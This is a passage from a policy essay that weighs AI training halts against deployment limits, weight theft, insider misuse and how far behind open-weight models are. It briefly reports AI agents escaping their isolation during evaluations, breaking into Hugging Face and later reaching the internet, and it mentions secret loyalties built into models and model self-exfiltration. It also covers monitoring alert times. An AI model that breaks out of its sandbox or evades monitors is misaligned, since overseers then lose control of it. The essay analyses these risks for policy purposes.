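All of this rests on the reasons two companies gave over about five months, and they may have had others. A company that has just lost control of its agents has to be seen to act, while the blame for misuse by customers is spread more widely. Halting training is also expensive, which alone could explain why the companies didn't do it over misuse. Still, their stated reasons fit what they did. After the escapes, they stopped running models and repaired the isolation, and neither step would have done much to stop a malicious customer.

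### When the user works for the developer

Misuse can also happen before release. A developer's own staff can use a model months before anyone else, sometimes without its filters and with access to powerful tools. Limits on customer access would not stop an employee who intends harm.

An ordinary employee is the easier case. A developer can treat staff much as it treats customers, by recording what they ask, leaving the filters on for people who don't need the raw model, and requiring a second person's approval before anyone removes them. There are also likely to be few attackers. At the rate in the earlier example, one person in a million per year, a company with 5,000 employees would expect one would-be attacker every 200 years. That rate is a guess, and a spy may apply for a job to get access, but a company can screen 5,000 people far more thoroughly than 10 million customers.

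Leaders are harder, because they decide what the safeguards are and who gets around them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Anyone attempting a coup today needs many others to go along with it, such as soldiers and officials, and these people can refuse. The paper describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

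- heads of government or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them;
- leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then rely on, including military ones;
- a few senior people could have sole access to extraordinary abilities in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

The strictest deployment limit, keeping a model inside the company, protects the public from malicious customers but gives the company's leaders an ability that no one else has. This complicates the case for deployment limits. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the most advanced systems with several independent parties, and vetted access partly does this. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, about 200 other organisations could eventually use it, so Anthropic's leaders were not the only people with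 such a tool. A company that gave no outsiders access would lack this check.

Leaders who planned to abuse a model would be unlikely to halt their own company's training. A halt that governments imposed on every developer could work, because it would keep the necessary capabilities from being developed. The coups described in the paper depend on AI well beyond the level that triggers today's weapons thresholds. If nobody outside a company could check how its leaders used such a system, that would be a good reason to stop the company from training one, even though the danger is misuse.

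The paper emphasizes oversight more than halts. It recommends that developers adopt and enforce rules against misuse by insiders and audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments supervise the leading projects more closely. Amodei's proposal to put independent evaluators inside companies, with employee-level access, could also help. An evaluator might notice that three executives were using an unfiltered version of the model. But an evaluator who depends on the company's goodwill can lose access just when it matters, so that access needs a legal basis.

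### Would limits inside the company be enough?

In some cases, models have been dangerous before release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few staff access to a model trained to work on long tasks. They saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It then used those failures to write new tests and improve the model. Limiting internal deployment was a sensible response because the failures appeared when staff used the model.

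Anthropic is trying a more general limit. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to keep AI from taking over its own improvement. Two weeks gives people time to run tests, but OpenAI's experience with its long-running model suggests that some problems show up only in real use. The wait is therefore more useful if a small group uses the model under close watch during it.

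Limits on staff use would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were being tested. Rules for internal deployment therefore have to cover every run in which a model can act, including training and evaluation. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every run that used tools. It says it had concentrated on internal deployments and large reinforcement learning runs.

Under the new system, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. If the alert suggests a breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour is far better than the nine days that passed in July, but it is still a long time when hundreds of agents can work in parallel. OpenAI also redesigned its networks so that breaking through one barrier should not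 be enough to reach the internet, but an agent reached it a month later.

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. They are probably right, because an agent needs to find only one way out that the designers of its isolation missed.

A developer can make the limits stricter by removing the model's network connection and then its tools. But many reinforcement learning tasks need tools, so strict enough limits halt that kind of training. Pretraining can continue because the model isn't acting during it. Tightening limits in this way seems a better way to decide what to stop than a general rule about dangerous abilities. If the isolation has failed, the developer should stop the runs that depend on it until someone has repaired and tested it, as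 OpenAI did for two weeks in the summer and eleven days in the autumn.

The remedy should therefore depend on how a capability would do harm, whatever subject the trigger names. Astra needed restrictions on customers because criminals would want its help, and it needed isolation and monitoring because it could attack computers on its own. A rule that required only one of these for cyber capabilities would have left the other danger in place. If a model can advise on biological weapons, the likely dangers before release are that staff misuse it or someone steals its weights, so controls on staff and protection of the weights matter more than stopping the next training run. If a model could give a company's leaders power over everyone else, the remedy has to come from outside the company and may have to include a training halt.

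## What if the model weights are stolen?

Every limit on use depends on keeping the weights safe, because a thief can run the model without any of its safeguards. After a theft, vetting customers achieves little, since the people it is meant to keep out no longer need an account.

The risk of theft gives supporters of training halts a strong reply. A developer may have to protect dangerous weights for years from every criminal group and intelligence service that wants them, and a single successful theft is enough to get around a deployment limit. The limit therefore works only as long as the company's security holds. A halt avoids this risk because the dangerous model is never created.

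An unreleased model can still be stolen if its developer keeps the weights. In August 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model that it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains many exploratory versions like this one.

Theft is also far cheaper than training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would have to pay only to run the finished model, which cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so.

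### Who would want the weights?

A state would probably keep stolen weights to itself, since they are worth more if rivals don't have them. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes a hostile state that uses a frontier model for its military, surveillance and economy to make a totalitarian regime permanent. Selling access would earn such a state little because, as Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a country like Russia lacks the chips and scale to compete with OpenAI on price. The model would therefore stay with a fairly small number of people, and a lone attacker elsewhere would gain nothing. The danger would come from the state's own hackers, weapons scientists and police.

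A criminal group would be more likely to use the model for fraud and ransomware, or to sell unfiltered access to other criminals. It could also demand money from the developer in return for not publishing the weights. Most such groups want money, so they have little reason to start an epidemic, but they might not care much who buys access.

The third kind of thief publishes the weights. This could be an angry employee, or an outsider who believes everyone should have the model. Publication increases the risk of biological weapons the most, because the model then reaches the very rare person who wants to kill many people. One kind of theft can also lead to another, for instance if someone steals the state's copy and posts it online.

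RAND pointed to leaks of model weights from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, and judged that at least one of the leaked models was among the best in the world at the time. As far as is publicly known, nobody has since stolen the weights of a leading closed model.

That record is some evidence about how often weights are stolen and published, since people would notice publication. Suppose five leading developers have kept their weights closed for the three years since the Mistral leak, for a total of 15 developer-years. If each had a 5 percent chance a year of losing its weights to someone who published them, the chance of no such case would be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent. At 20 percent a year, it would be under 4 percent. So the developers' security is probably not terrible, but a 5 percent annual risk fits the record quite well.

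The record is much weaker evidence about secret theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Advanced intruders also tend to stay in a system for years before anyone finds them.

### The five security levels

Most of this debate uses a scale from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, and estimated which attackers could use each. From this they defined five security levels, each of which includes the measures of the levels below it.

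| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and insiders | Weights reachable only through narrow, monitored software |
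| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Specialists therefore disagree about whether a policy that requires "SL5 security" sets a standard that is necessary or even achievable.

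Attackers have also changed since 2024. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored operations and individuals. If so, a criminal group may now be able to carry out some attacks that RAND expected only from states, and a company that met SL3 in 2024 may need additional measures to stop the same criminals today. Defenders also have AI, which may partly offset this.

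### Where developers stand

Outsiders have little information about which attackers an AI company could stop from stealing its model weights. By December 2025, eleven of twelve published safety policies covered the security of weights, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but a policy can cover the subject without identifying those attackers. For instance, a passage METR quotes from OpenAI's framework requires "appropriate security controls" while the company develops a High model.

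Anthropic's ASL-3 standard guards against non-state thieves and aims to make theft impossible for states "without significant expense", as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer. This roughly corresponds to SL3. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's 2026 policy keeps ASL-3 protections on all its models and requires security against insiders. Its recommendations for the whole industry go further than ASL-3, referring to SL4 and to insiders up to and including the chief executive.

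Anthropic also aims to start "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of security, but it describes its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. It later decided to delay pretraining by at least six weeks, partly to improve weight security, which suggests that it did not think its existing protections were good enough for the next model.

Developers' actual security may fall short of their policies. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker says that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this is likely to become rarer. A company that does this fails SL2, however secure its data centres are.

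### Two incidents in the autumn of 2026

In October, a security startup called Cathedral told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral months before. Its researchers were working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), the agents got in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. They reached meeting records, salary and job offer details, and staff chats about advanced AI models.

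Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems. It said that they had not touched model weights or the code of its AI systems, and that they had earlier spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

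Cathedral and Anthropic both have an interest in how the incident is described. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and investors already value it at $1.4 billion, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Anthropic wants customers and governments to trust it. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post and thought the researchers had found a serious problem. He said outside software is a problem for every company, but that Anthropic could have handled it better.

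The intrusion is not evidence that Cathedral could have taken the weights, but it isn't good evidence that they were out of reach either, because Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, and a hostile state would have kept going. Anthropic's own software withstood the agents for days before they got in through a supplier's software. This fits one of RAND's main warnings, that heavy investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

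The other incident allegedly involved an insider. On September 30, OpenAI found a recording device hidden behind a television in a conference room. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers nine days later. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations, and that OpenAI had no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant danger, and SL1 and SL2 do little to stop them.

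Both cases mostly exposed staff conversations. Chats and meetings may include ideas about how to build the next model, and a later RAND report on such ideas concludes that they are much harder to contain than weights. Developers can keep weights in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A thief with good enough ideas and enough chips could train a similar model without stealing the original weights.

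### How theft changes the numbers

The earlier example can include theft. As before, the figures are illustrative. If everyone could use the model without safeguards, there would be 0.2 extra attacks a year, while access for 10,000 vetted users would mean 0.0002. Now add a 5 percent chance each year that someone steals the weights and publishes them. For a year of full exposure, theft adds:

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 extra attacks

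That is fifty times the figure for the vetted users. A company in this position would waste effort on even stricter vetting, because almost all the remaining danger comes from theft.

The comparison depends heavily on how widely the company offers the model. The last column of the table gives the yearly chance of the weights being stolen and published at which theft becomes as dangerous as misuse by people with access.

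| Who has access | Extra attacks a year by those users | Extra attacks a year through theft, at 5% | Chance of theft at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million users, 10% of attackers get past safeguards | 0.02 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10,000 vetted users | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 5,000 employees | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05% |

Misuse by customers is still a bigger problem than theft when anyone can use the model behind ordinary filters, but theft becomes the bigger problem once deployment limits are strict. A developer that relies on vetted access therefore has to reduce the chance that its weights are stolen and published to below about one in a thousand a year before vetting is its main concern again.

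Anterola and colleagues' rough estimates for cybercrime support the same conclusion. By their figures, a 5 percent chance of publication would cost an additional $6.8 billion a year, about 23 times as much as the vetted channel.

Theft is also permanent, because nobody can recall published weights. If the 5 percent annual risk continues for ten years, the chance that the weights get out is about 40 percent. Assuming full exposure from the year of the theft onward, the expected number of extra attacks over the decade is about 0.48, compared with 0.002 from the vetted users. This estimate overstates the danger if society's defences improve, or if better models become freely available anyway.

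The example assumes that a published model is as easy to use as a public service, although the largest models take up terabytes and need expensive machines. This difficulty may delay misuse only briefly, because somebody would probably offer the stolen model online. The example also leaves out theft by a state that keeps the weights secret. Such a theft adds almost nothing to the number of lone attackers, and its harm has to be estimated separately.

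### What a halt would protect

Halting the next training run doesn't protect weights that already exist. In the example, the existing model still adds 0.01 attacks a year through theft, however long the halt lasts. Better security that cuts the chance of theft from 5 percent to 0.5 percent lowers this to 0.001, and deleting every copy lowers it to zero. A less drastic option is to stop running the model and store it offline, where there are far fewer ways to reach it.

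A halt does keep stronger weights from existing before the company can protect them. Suppose again that the next model would raise each attacker's chance of success by 10 percentage points instead of 2. Without safeguards, it would lead to one extra attack a year, so a 5 percent chance of theft would add 0.05 expected attacks a year, five times as many as for the current model. To train the next model without raising the risk from theft, the company would first have to cut the chance of theft to 1 percent.

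A training halt can also leave foreign rivals with weaker models to steal. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, partly because the Chinese companies would have worse models and algorithms to steal. This is an advantage over a deployment limit, which leaves the best weights in a data centre where they could be stolen.

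The risk of theft therefore supports a conditional halt. Developers who expect their next model to reach a dangerous capability should not train it until they can protect its weights. Karnofsky's weapons example already contained this rule, and Anthropic's delay to pretraining is a short, voluntary version of it. A weapons capability alone would still not be enough to justify a halt, because a company with good enough security could go ahead.

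The condition also gives the company a reason to improve its security, because it can't start the next training run until it does. Under an unconditional halt, spending on security wouldn't bring that run any closer. The company will be tempted to declare the work finished too early, so someone outside it should test whether it meets the standard.

### Can a company keep weights from a leading state?

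How long such a halt would last depends on the security standard. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach. It also believed that nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products and standard practice to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) is a first draft of the requirements for SL5, published in March 2026 after work with security staff from the leading developers. The goal is for companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The requirements are designed for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

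Their design puts the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connection. Only approved code can run there, and a physical limit on outgoing data makes it hard to remove the weights even if every other defence fails. If the weights fill one terabyte and the enclave can send out one megabyte a second, copying them would take almost 12 days even if the thief used the whole connection. At a tenth of that speed, it would take nearly four months. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure incredibly useful, while others thought it both ineffective and harmful to normal work.

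Several parts don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues write that today's AI chips lack some of the protections they need, and new hardware features take years to develop. Private companies may be unable to vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. Large data transfers between sites would have to use encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. No one knows how to reliably detect hostile material hidden in data a developer brings in.

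Halting now until SL5 is ready would therefore take one to three years if everything went to plan. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right, the halt would never end. Anyone who proposes it should acknowledge that it could be indefinite.

But some triggers need less than SL5. If the fear is that a novice will use the model to make a known biological weapon, the thieves who matter most are terrorists, criminals and people who would publish the weights. SL3 is meant to stop these groups, and SL4 would leave some margin for attackers who have become more capable. Theft by a state matters less directly, because the state may already employ experts who can make such weapons, but it could still lose its copy to someone else.

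States have much more to gain from a model that can automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues name a company close to building one as a primary use case for SL5, because its models would be worth more for internal research than for sale to customers. Theft is the best argument for a long halt here, but the ability to automate AI research is a different trigger from help with weapons, and much of the fear about it is of losing control.

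The strictest security is also hard to combine with wide release. The isolated network in the draft is for development, training and internal use, and RAND thought more research was needed before a company could serve customers from an SL5 system. A company with millions of users has to send out far more data and leave more ways in than one that keeps its model to itself and can cut the connection to the outside. Limiting deployment can therefore make theft harder, and the 5 percent in the last row of the table is probably too high for a company that uses its model only on an isolated network.

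The same isolation should also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to outside computers. But a developer can protect only its own weights. A state that fails to steal them can try a competitor with weaker security, or wait until its own developers have trained an equally capable model.

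## What if other developers soon reach the same capability?

Suppose a company keeps a dangerous model from the public, vets the few people who may use it and protects the weights from theft. Eight months later, another developer trains an equally capable model and posts its weights online. The first company's limits don't apply to the new model, and nobody can recall weights once they are public, so from then on anyone can have the capability without limits.

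When OpenAI restricted Astra, Nick Mo, the chief executive of a security company, told Muncaster that open-weight models already had similar capabilities and that criminals were using versions without refusals. He was exaggerating. In July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but it was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Even so, if other developers are only months behind, limits on the leading model can't be a permanent answer to misuse.

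### How a capability spreads

The cost of training a model to any fixed level keeps falling, because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these cut the cost each year by a factor of:

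2^(12/24 + 12/9) ≈ 3.6

Language models may follow a different rate, but one case comes close. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which works out at a factor of about 3.2 a year. If a dangerous capability first costs $1 billion, a factor of 3.6 would give these prices:

| Years after the leader | Cost of training an equal model |
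|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion |
| 1 | $280 million |
| 2 | $79 million |
| 3 | $22 million |
| 5 | $1.7 million |

The same trends let the leader train a more capable model for the same money, so Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to stay ahead. But that lead makes no difference to an attacker who needs only the older level of capability.

Developers who are behind can use published methods instead of inventing their own. This has become harder as leading developers publish less. For example, OpenAI described how it built GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. Ideas can still spread when employees change jobs, and two teams can discover the same technique independently.

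Distillation has become a much bigger concern. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In the same report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it warned that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

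In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies, including Alibaba and Z.ai, in a joint advisory. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and say that it significantly shortens development and lowers its cost. However, EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic and the US government also have reasons to stress how much their rivals copy.

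Deployment limits slow this kind of copying because a company that wants millions of answers a day can hide much more easily among ordinary customers than among a few hundred vetted organisations. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases up to August, only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class.

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, others can use it without having to train or copy anything. They may still need expensive servers at first, but that obstacle soon shrinks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI from a year or less earlier.

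### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers estimate the lag between open and closed models by finding the older closed model that a new open one matches and counting the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

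*How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag further behind closed ones on benchmarks with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to the size of the gap.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | about 3 |
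| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability of GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

I don't see a clear trend in these numbers. AISI measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and its tests suggest the gap has since narrowed, but Epoch AI's general estimate grew slightly. The methods also differ too much to read a difference of a month or two as progress.

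The lag could also be longer for the abilities that worry people most. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In October Epoch AI placed the best open model, GLM-5.3, level with the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting from GLM-5.3's release in August, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

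Open models are also cheap and have weak safeguards. AISI estimates that one long attack simulation costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, versus about $85 with similar closed models. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

### Using the lead time

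Lead time is the time between the first developer reaching a capability and that capability becoming widely available. If it can't last forever, it makes sense to use it to prepare. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner, calls this period an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability. A government that wants to know who is building the most advanced AI can watch a few enormous computing clusters, because building it always requires them. But the ability to help a novice make smallpox remains dangerous after it stops being new, and it keeps getting cheaper to build. Controls on it would have to cover more and more people, and would become less and less effective. Toner compares this to a world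 in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion.

Nuclear controls had an easier task. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that these controls relied on enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, and still took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

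Toner still supports delaying the spread of a capability, and approves of the current arrangement, in which leading models stay closed and open equivalents follow months or years later. She wants society to use the delay to prepare. For cyber, this could mean helping power and water companies rework their security. For biology, it could mean screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing vaccines that work against many germs.

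In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controls on who can build and access AI become less practical as the number of developers grows, and that these controls also block good uses. They therefore want to combine the controls with adaptation, which they define as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) applies a similar idea to the company's own products. It says that advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide, and that defenders have a "limited window of time" to get ahead. OpenAI therefore opposes limiting such models to a very small group of partners, and wants to reach small hospitals and water utilities through intermediaries such as security vendors. OpenAI sells these models and so benefits commercially from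 wide access, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

The strategy fails if the buffer is too short. Toner concedes that she doesn't like society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil. She also limits her argument to misuse, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

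### Can defenders keep up?

The best public test so far is Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to Mythos months before most people. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a review of Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its AI has found. After seven months, the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

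The number of reports waiting for a fix more than doubled in two months, while the number of fixes rose by 15. At the start of that period, in September, Garrity (2026) counted 2,096 reported findings and 202 fixed ones in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that total findings rose by nearly 12,000, to 37,966, over the same two months.

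This is probably not as bad as it looks. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the ledger covers only Anthropic's reports to open-source projects, and leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic also updates the ledger irregularly. Some findings don't need a fix. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn reports, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities.

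But good reports can overwhelm people too. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes receiving 372 of them at one in the morning for radare2, a program of over a million lines that one person maintains as a hobby. pancake found no false alarms among them. Under the project's rules, every known flaw should be disclosed and fixed within 24 hours. Mozilla, with over 100 developers working on it, took about two months to put 271 fixes from Mythos into Firefox.

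AI can also write fixes, but somebody still has to check them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, try to repair six complicated flaws in real software. The models seldom closed every way of exploiting a flaw without breaking something else, though newer models may do better.

A fix doesn't protect users until it reaches them, and attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox fixes that were public but not yet shipped into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to both write and deliver fixes faster.

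OpenAI wrote in April that attackers were already using AI to improve phishing messages, develop malware faster and avoid detection, and that even mid-tier models could give them a meaningful advantage. Attackers also benefit from old weaknesses, such as outdated systems and inconsistent patching. Organisations can deal with many of these during the lead time without access to a leading model.

### Comparing four responses

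Suppose the leader reaches a dangerous cyber capability in month 0, and a follower publishes an equally capable open-weight model in month 8. Defenders need 12 months to fix the flaws that such a model can exploit. Attackers then have an advantage for:

12 − 8 = 4 months

Eight months is a little longer than most of the cyber estimates above, and the patching figures suggest that 12 months may be optimistic. The example also treats defenders as going from fully exposed to fully protected in a day. It is still good enough to compare the possible responses.

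**Limits by the leader alone.** If the leader published its weights at once, attackers would have 12 months. The leader cuts this to four months by keeping the model closed and giving it to vetted defenders. It can't shorten those four months, because the follower decides when to publish.

If only the leader halts, and does so after reaching the capability, its existing model keeps that capability, the follower still reaches it in month 8, and the exposure is still four months. If the leader instead stops just before month 0, the follower has no finished model to copy or steal. Suppose this delays the follower by three months, to month 11. Defenders don't have the model either, so suppose they need 18 months instead of 12. The exposure then grows to seven months. An early halt leaves less exposure than deployment limits only if it delays the follower by more than it delays the defenders.

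I doubt a single company's halt would delay followers much. Two companies made the April 2026 jump in cyber ability within the same month, so if either had stopped, followers could have copied the other. Slowing all the leading American companies, as Lifland and colleagues propose, makes more sense because it would leave followers with few other companies to copy.

If a halt binds every developer from month 0, the leader's existing model can still help defenders while the follower makes no progress. A four-month halt moves the follower's release from month 8 to month 12, when the defenders are ready. This is the strongest case for halting training because of misuse, since no single company can get the same result by limiting its own model.

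**Release rules binding everyone.** Followers could instead keep training, as long as they withheld the weights of any model with the capability and properly limited its use. The follower reaches the capability in month 8 but does not publish the weights until month 12, so defenders again finish in time and everyone keeps the benefits of further training.

| Response | Weights available to anyone | Defenders ready | Exposure |
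|---|---|---|---|
| Leader publishes its weights | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| Limits by the leader alone | Month 8 | Month 12 | 4 months |
| Early halt by the leader alone | Month 11 | Month 18 | 7 months |
| Four-month halt binding everyone | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| Release rules binding everyone | Month 12 | Month 12 | None, unless weights leak |

Release rules and a halt do equally well in theory, but release rules are easier to break. A company that already has the weights can publish them in an afternoon, as can a thief who steals them, whereas a company that breaks a halt must first spend months training. If each holder has a 5 percent chance a year of losing control of its weights, the chance that at least one of two holders does so during the four months that matter here is only about 3 percent. For a short delay, release rules are therefore nearly as good as a halt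 and require giving up much less.

Release rules would have to cover the models that existing arrangements tend to miss. For example, the White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't apply to open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Who would a general halt have to stop?

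A halt meant to prevent misuse has to stop the followers, because the leader can already limit the deployment of its own model. In the example, the developer that matters is eight months behind, and others are further back. Within a few years, a rule that applied only to the largest training runs would no longer cover any of them, because reproducing the capability would take less computing. At the rate in the earlier table, reproducing it after a three-year halt would cost $22 million, an amount many companies and universities could afford. Costs might fall more slowly if the halt also stopped research into better algorithms, but cheaper chips would still lower them.

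Other developers may not need a large training run to reach the same capability. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining. A ban on new pretraining would not have prevented that improvement. Since people can download models like these, a general halt would also have to stop anyone with enough chips from training them further. MIRI's draft agreement addresses this with a separate, lower cap on further training.

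Toner suspects that many people who cite misuse to call for strict controls are at least as worried about AI taking over, and choose misuse because it sounds more respectable. That choice weakens their case, because a halt aimed at misuse has to reach ever smaller developers for as long as the old capability stays dangerous, while a halt aimed at loss of control can focus on the most capable models, at least at first.

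### Do defenders need the capable models?

The main argument against a general halt is that it would deprive defenders of tools they need. The case of radare2 gives some support for this. Its maintainer had already found flaws through OpenAI's vetted programme and fixed them all, and Mythos then found 372 more. If developers had stopped before Mythos, those flaws would have stayed hidden until someone else's model found them.

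Open models also help defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and that its chief executive believes systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Most defenders can't use new findings as fast as they receive them. A maintainer with hundreds of unfixed reports gains little from a model that finds more, but would gain a lot from a few months to catch up. The argument is strongest when finding flaws is the bottleneck, and it is weaker now because, as Anthropic itself says, the bottleneck is checking and fixing them. A halt that started after the leader had the capability would give defenders both the model and the time, while an earlier halt would give them only the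 time.

### Biology is slower to defend

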